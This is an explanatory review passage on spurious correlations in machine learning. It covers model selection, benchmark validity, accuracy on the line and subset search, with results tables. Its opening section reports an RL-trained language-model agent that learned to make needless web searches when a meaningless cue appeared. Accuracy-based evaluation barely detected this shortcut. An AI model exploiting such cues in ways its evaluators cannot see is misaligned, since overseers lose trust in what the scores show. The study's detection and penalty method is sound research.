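In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the SubpopBench team) looked for shortcuts in a large language model. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers, to train an agent on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The agent could use web search, which suits the factual questions, and a Python interpreter, which suits the maths.

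Every factual question carried a cue, such as a tag that looked like a web-index reference, but no maths problem did. The cue gave no information about whether a search was needed. The team then tested the agent on maths problems with and without the cue. Some were held-out problems from DeepMath, which was also the training source, and others were simpler problems from GSM8K. All figures are in per cent.

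| Cue and test set | Searched, with cue | Searched, without | Correct, with cue | Correct, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag, DeepMath | 22.6 | 2.7 | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Web-index tag, GSM8K | 40.1 | 0.9 | 83.0 | 84.4 |
| Reference tag, DeepMath | 9.5 | 1.8 | 56.4 | 57.8 |
| Reference tag, GSM8K | 21.3 | 1.2 | 86.4 | 89.2 |
| Instruction on answer format, DeepMath | 23.4 | 1.7 | 48.8 | 57.4 |
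| Instruction on answer format, GSM8K | 9.5 | 0.0 | 81.6 | 93.4 |

Before this training, the same cues changed the search rate by less than half a point, so the agent learned the shortcut during training. The web-index tag added 39 points to the search rate on GSM8K but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. Such a shortcut would barely show up in an evaluation based on final answers, including worst-group accuracy.

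In the reverse experiment, attaching programming cues to the maths problems in training hardly increased needless use of Python on factual questions. The team's explanation is that the agent had learned to use search well but not Python. Its validation accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions and stayed between 45% and 50% on maths. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since programming cues attached to the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points.

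In group-shift terms, maths problems with a cue are a group with no training examples, so neither resampling nor reweighting could have broken the link between the cues and searching. The team instead used a second language model to judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. The cues then changed the search rate by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy on maths problems with a cue rose in all six comparisons.

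## How far can the benchmark scores be trusted?

A method's worst-group accuracy depends heavily on how researchers select the trained model they report, and its rank can change between benchmarks. Models that rely on shortcuts score well on many domain generalisation benchmarks because the shortcuts still work in most of the test data. Worst-group accuracy can also rise while a classifier becomes less useful.

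### Choosing a model by its average accuracy

Model selection is the choice of hyperparameters and of when to stop training, which researchers usually base on a validation score. If that score is average accuracy, it favours models that rely on the shortcut, just as ERM does, because the small groups hardly affect an average.

Suppose that three trained models have the following accuracies, in per cent, on CelebA validation data with roughly the training proportions.

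| | Share of data | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 44% | 97 | 93 | 93 |
| Non-blond men | 41% | 99 | 95 | 96 |
| Blond women | 14% | 88 | 93 | 97 |
| Blond men | 1% | 45 | 88 | 40 |
| Overall accuracy | | 96.0 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Worst-class accuracy | | 85.1 | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 45 | 88 | 40 |

Selecting models by overall accuracy favours model A, although model B is almost twice as accurate on blond men. Worst-class accuracy, a model's accuracy on the label it classifies least accurately, needs no attribute labels and correctly ranks B above A. But it ranks model C highest, even though C has the lowest worst-group accuracy of the three.

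Yang and colleagues compared 14 selection criteria that use no attribute labels. For each criterion, they chose the stopping point in training with the best validation score, then measured how far test worst-group accuracy there fell below the highest value at any stopping point. The table gives this gap in points for six of the criteria.

| Criterion | Mean of 12 datasets | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | CXRMultisite | NICO++ |
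|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 2.4 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| Mean of the class accuracies | 3.4 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Smallest gap between class accuracies | 5.5 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 6.2 | 27.2 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 6.7 | 2.6 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Overall accuracy | 10.2 | 7.2 | 18.6 | 30.9 | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| Lowest calibration error | 17.9 | 11.0 | 20.5 | 20.3 | 8.2 | 20.0 |

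Worst-class accuracy was the best criterion for choosing the stopping point on 10 of the 12 datasets, but the comparison did not cover the choice of hyperparameters. Yang and colleagues used worst-class accuracy for both choices in their main experiments, and worst-group accuracy was on average less than two points lower than with selection that used validation attributes.

Most of this advantage comes from correcting for unequal class sizes. On the six datasets with strongly unequal classes, overall accuracy lost 16.4 points on average and worst-class accuracy lost 2.7. On the other six, they lost 3.9 and 2.0 points.

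### When worst-class accuracy misleads

Worst-class accuracy is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy when the worst group is a small part of its class. Blond men are about 6% of the blond people in CelebA, so a 50-point drop in accuracy on them lowers accuracy on the blond class by three points. A small improvement on blond women can hide that drop, as it does for model C.

The loss on Waterbirds is small partly because of its unusual validation set, in which half of the waterbirds are over land. In that set, a 50-point drop in accuracy on waterbirds over land would lower accuracy on the waterbird class by 25 points. With the training proportions, only 5% of waterbirds would be over land, and the same drop would lower class accuracy by 2.5 points.

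Selecting models by worst-class accuracy can also focus on the wrong class. If one class is the hardest for every model, perhaps because many of its labels are wrong, models are compared only on that class, even if some of them fail on a minority group in an easier class.

On CXRMultisite, all 14 criteria lost between 6 and 10 points. Given the random split, the smallest group, pneumonia cases from CheXpert, should have about 34 images in the validation set and 68 in the test set. If a model's true accuracy on this group is 50%, the standard error is nearly 9 points on the validation images and 6 on the test images. Part of the loss probably reflects luck, since Yang and colleagues used the test score to identify the benchmark's best stopping point. Selection would be unreliable with so few images even if attribute labels were available.

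### The lowest of many noisy scores

Having many groups makes worst-group accuracy harder to measure. Yang and colleagues planned 25 validation and 50 test images for each combination of class and context in NICO++, and the size of the test set implies about 350 groups. If a model were exactly 80% accurate in every group, chance alone would typically bring the lowest group's score down to about 62% with 50 images per group, and to about 56% with 25. The group with the lowest validation score would therefore often not be the lowest in the test data.

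Some of the groups that determine the NICO++ scores are even smaller. Without attribute labels, reweighting scored exactly 25.0% in all three runs, and classifier retraining scored exactly 33.3%. Neither score is possible in a group of 50 images. In a group of 12, for example, one image would change the score by eight points, more than most differences between methods on this dataset.

The number of classes matters too. Choosing the stopping point with the smallest gap between class accuracies lost 27.2 points on NICO++, which has 60 classes. A model that does almost equally badly on every class has a small gap, so this criterion can select a model from early in training, before it has learned much.

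### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared the worst-group accuracies that SubpopBench reports for the same methods on different datasets. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

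That reversal depends on which results one compares. DFR scores highest on both datasets in the SubpopBench results without attribute labels. The ranking of methods on NICO++ is also unstable because its groups are small, so noise may explain part of the disagreement. But Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement in the published WILDS results.

They propose that a useful benchmark should meet three conditions:

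- **ERM failure:** a model trained by ERM should be much less accurate on some groups than on others.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark should rank methods in much the same way as other benchmarks that pose a similar problem.

To decide which benchmarks pose a similar problem, they measure how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task:

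$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{wg}} \mid X_{\text{wg}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{wg}} \mid X_{\text{wg}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

Here $X_{\text{wg}}$ and $Y_{\text{wg}}$ are the inputs and labels of the worst test group. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a network trained by ERM, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same network trained with group reweighting. $K$ is high when reweighting makes the correct labels of the worst group much more probable. The published values are presumably averages per example, because they are so small. If so, and if the logarithm is natural, the value of 1.32 for Waterbirds means that the reweighted network typically gives the correct label 3.7 times the probability that the ERM network does.

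Unlike normalised mutual information, $K$ depends on how easily a network can recognise the attribute. Bell and colleagues confirmed this by adding noise to Waterbirds images. Noise in the background lowered $K$ because it made the shortcut harder to use, while noise on the bird raised $K$. Neither change affected mutual information. Replacing the reweighted network with one trained by Group DRO gave almost the same values of $K$ across datasets, with a correlation of 0.97.

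Bell and colleagues also built two datasets as checks. Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. Animals vs. Plants has the same group sizes as Waterbirds, but its attribute is whether a photograph comes from Asia or Europe. A classifier on pretrained features could not predict this attribute better than chance.

### Which benchmarks fail the tests

The table gives results for ten benchmarks. The two middle columns are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column shows how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in $K$ grows, so a higher number is better.

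| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups with ERM | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
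| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three tests, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only convergent validity. The case against ImageNetBG is the strongest because its groups are just its classes, and ERM does about equally well on all of them.

The case against MultiNLI is weaker. Bell and colleagues note that values of $K$ from different kinds of network are not comparable, and the study's only other text benchmark is CivilComments. One comparison cannot show a trend, so the test for MultiNLI must have used image datasets too. The tests also have no fixed pass mark. MetaShift passes with the same spread across methods, to one decimal place, as Animals vs. Plants.

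$K$ can also be high without a spurious correlation. CheXpert has a slightly higher $K$ than Waterbirds, yet its attributes carry almost no information about the label. About 90% of its images belong to one class, and giving all groups equal weight also gives the two classes equal weight. At a ratio of 9 to 1, that alone raises the log-odds of the rare class by 2.2. CheXpert's high $K$ therefore probably reflects class imbalance.

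NICO++ has a $K$ of −0.47, which means reweighting made the correct labels of its worst group less probable. This fits the design described in *NICO++* (2023). Compared with eight other datasets, NICO++ has the largest change in how the images look and the smallest change in how they relate to labels. It tests a model's ability to handle unfamiliar contexts more than its ability to ignore misleading ones.

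### Choosing a method from the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to calculate $K$ for their own data, find the valid benchmark with the closest value, and use the method that did best there. They tested this advice by treating each dataset in turn as a new problem, including Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects grouped by world region.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for three ways of choosing a method. Averaging over all benchmarks always selects Group DRO, and averaging over the valid ones always selects resampling.

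| New problem | Best on average, all benchmarks | Best on average, valid benchmarks | Best on the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| CheXpert | 71.8 | 74.2 | 74.0 |
| Citybirds | 89.5 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Colored MNIST | 70.8 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| MetaShift | 75.9 | 80.0 | 72.3 |
| NICO++ | 33.3 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| Waterbirds | 84.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 |
| Dollar Street | 58.7 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
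| Mean | 71.5 | 72.3 | 71.8 |

Choosing a method by its results on the closest benchmark gave the best result on four datasets and tied for best on a fifth, but most of the leads were about a point or less. On MetaShift, this approach did nearly eight points worse than resampling. Its success on Waterbirds is unsurprising, because the closest benchmark was Citybirds, which Bell and colleagues made by copying Waterbirds. On average, always using resampling worked slightly better.

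A low $K$ may be more useful as a warning. Dollar Street has a low $K$, which suggests that spurious correlations are not the main reason accuracy differs between regions. A method designed to remove shortcuts may therefore be the wrong remedy.

### Accuracy on the line

Researchers have repeatedly found that models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data also have higher accuracy on shifted data. They call this pattern "accuracy on the line", because the models fall close to a straight line when the two accuracies are plotted against each other. In the formal version, there is a constant $a$ and a small $\epsilon$ such that every model $f$ satisfies

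$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f))\big| \le \epsilon$$

where ID stands for the training distribution and OOD for the shifted one. $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. When $a$ is positive, better ordinary accuracy goes with better accuracy under shift.

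Spurious correlations may still do serious harm in practice, although this pattern seems to imply that they do little. If they are harmful, the models that exploit them most should have high ordinary accuracy and low accuracy on shifted data. Teney, Lin and colleagues showed in 2023 that this inverse correlation occurs on several real datasets.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks are at fault. They derive conditions under which a shift can reliably test whether a model depends on spurious correlations, and show that accuracy on the line should not appear when these conditions hold. Yet most of the leading benchmarks show it. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper, gives a similar condition, that the spurious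 correlation must be reversed or become weak enough in the test data.

In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does (85% against 75%). The table compares the colour and shape rules at different colour accuracies in the test data, to show how weak the link between colour and label must be for the shape rule to score higher.

| Accuracy of colour at test | Shape rule at test | Colour rule at test | Rule with higher training accuracy |
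|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 80% | Also better at test |
| 60% | 75% | 60% | Worse at test |
| 10% | 75% | 10% | Worse at test |

When colour still predicts the label 80% of the time in the test domain, the correlation is weaker than in training but still useful. A method that successfully removes it will therefore score below ERM, even though the benchmark is meant to reward removing it. This could explain why V-REx scored about the same as ERM on PACS and Office-Home, but it does not show that V-REx would beat ERM on better benchmarks.

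If only average accuracy in places like the test domain matters, one can reasonably object that a model should use a correlation that still helps in a new hospital or country. The objection fails when the correlation harms a minority of cases within that domain, because average accuracy does not show that harm.

### Subsets in which better models do worse

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for minorities of test images on which better models do worse. Suppose a better model raises accuracy from 70% to 85% on 84% of the shifted test images but lowers it from 50% to 30% on the rest. Average accuracy still rises from 66.8% to 76.2%, so the drop can't be seen in the average.

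Their method, OODSelect, finds the harmed examples without group labels:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the training domains and measure their ordinary accuracy.
2. Record which shifted test examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Search for a subset of a chosen size $S$ on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with ordinary accuracy.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

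There are far too many subsets to try them all, so OODSelect gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\, \text{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}\big) + \lambda\big(S - \|s\|_1\big)^2$$

where $s$ is the list of weights and $\|s\|_1$ is their sum. The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size.

For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below. VLCS combines photographs from four older collections. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

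| Shifted test data | Examples | Correlation, all | Subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
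| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The chest X-ray result is the most striking. For models trained on four collections, the correlation was −0.99 on 30,000 images from a fifth collection (42% of the total). Random subsets of the same size showed a strong positive correlation, as the full data did. The correlation was still negative, though weaker, when the models used in the search and those used in the check came from different families of network.

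Salaudeen and colleagues say that the rank correlations don't change their conclusions. That is true for the X-rays, but the rank correlation is positive for PACS and for hospital 5 in Camelyon17, so a few unusual models may be responsible for those two results.

Wrong test labels could also produce a negative correlation, so the correlation alone does not prove that a shortcut is the cause. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", a weak model that recognises 70% of cats could match the wrong label up to 30% of the time, while a better model that recognises 95% could match it at most 5% of the time. To rule out general difficulty, Salaudeen and colleagues examined the examples that models misclassified most often. In small sets of these, the correlation was usually near zero, often because no model got them right. This check would miss mislabelled images if weak models sometimes predicted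 the wrong label they were given.

Some evidence suggests that the X-ray subset is medically meaningful. Patients with a condition in the "Pleural Other" category make up 68% of it, compared with 61% of all the test images. The share of X-rays with no finding is almost the same in both (39% and 38%), so a different mix of the two labels cannot explain the reversal. For the photographs, language models suggested descriptions such as "frost" and "motion blur", but Salaudeen and colleagues did not find these consistent or robust, so OODSelect can locate a failure without identifying its cause.

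### Test domains that a pretrained model may already know

Pretraining on huge public collections makes it hard to guarantee that a test domain is new to the model. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models without training them on any of the benchmark data. Models with higher ordinary accuracy also tended to be more accurate on the subsets selected by OODSelect, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17.

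A small gap between scores on the training and test domains is not necessarily evidence of robustness if the model was not trained specifically on either domain. Both could be equally unfamiliar to the model or, since many of the datasets are public, both could have been in its pretraining data. In either case, the split no longer separates familiar data from new data.

The choice of pretrained weights can matter more than the choice of method, as in Jeong and colleagues' results on Camelyon17. A fair comparison therefore has to start every method from the same weights. If the comparison is meant to support a claim about new domains, the models must also be either trained from scratch or pretrained on data that excludes the test domain.

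### What a high worst-group accuracy can hide

Worst-group accuracy does not measure precision, the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning the lowest precision for any class.

The example below uses 10,000 invented X-rays from two hospitals, with pneumonia rates close to those of the two sources in CXRMultisite. The last two columns give the number of X-rays each model labels "pneumonia", with the model's accuracy on the group in brackets.

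| Group | X-rays | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, pneumonia | 130 | 91 (70%) | 104 (80%) |
| Hospital A, healthy | 870 | 44 (95%) | 174 (80%) |
| Hospital B, pneumonia | 20 | 8 (40%) | 16 (80%) |
| Hospital B, healthy | 8,980 | 9 (99.9%) | 1,347 (85%) |
| All "pneumonia" answers | | 152 | 1,641 |
| Correct "pneumonia" answers | | 99 | 120 |
| Precision for pneumonia | | 65% | 7% |
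| Worst-group accuracy | | 40% | 80% |

Model 2 has twice the worst-group accuracy of model 1 and finds 21 more patients with pneumonia. It also raises 1,468 more false alarms, and about 13 in 14 of its "pneumonia" predictions are wrong. Whether model 2 is better depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Model 2 would rank far higher on a benchmark that reports only worst-group accuracy.

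The false alarms come mainly from the largest group, where a 15% error rate affects more than a thousand people. Worst-group accuracy doesn't account for group size, so a 15% error rate counts the same in this group as in a group of 20 patients. Even checking precision would not reveal the problem on a test set with four equal groups, because model 2's precision there would be 82%.

Yang and colleagues also describe a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Their selection results do suggest one, since stopping where calibration error was lowest lowered worst-group accuracy by 17.9 points on average. But they also report a negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and calibration error, which, taken literally, means that the two goals tend to improve together.

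Finally, the score covers only labelled attributes. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which reducing a model's reliance on one spurious attribute increased its reliance on another, and SubpopBench evaluates a single attribute per dataset. A method could therefore raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by relying on some other shortcut instead of the background, and this would be visible in the group accuracies only if the new shortcut also failed in one of the four groups.
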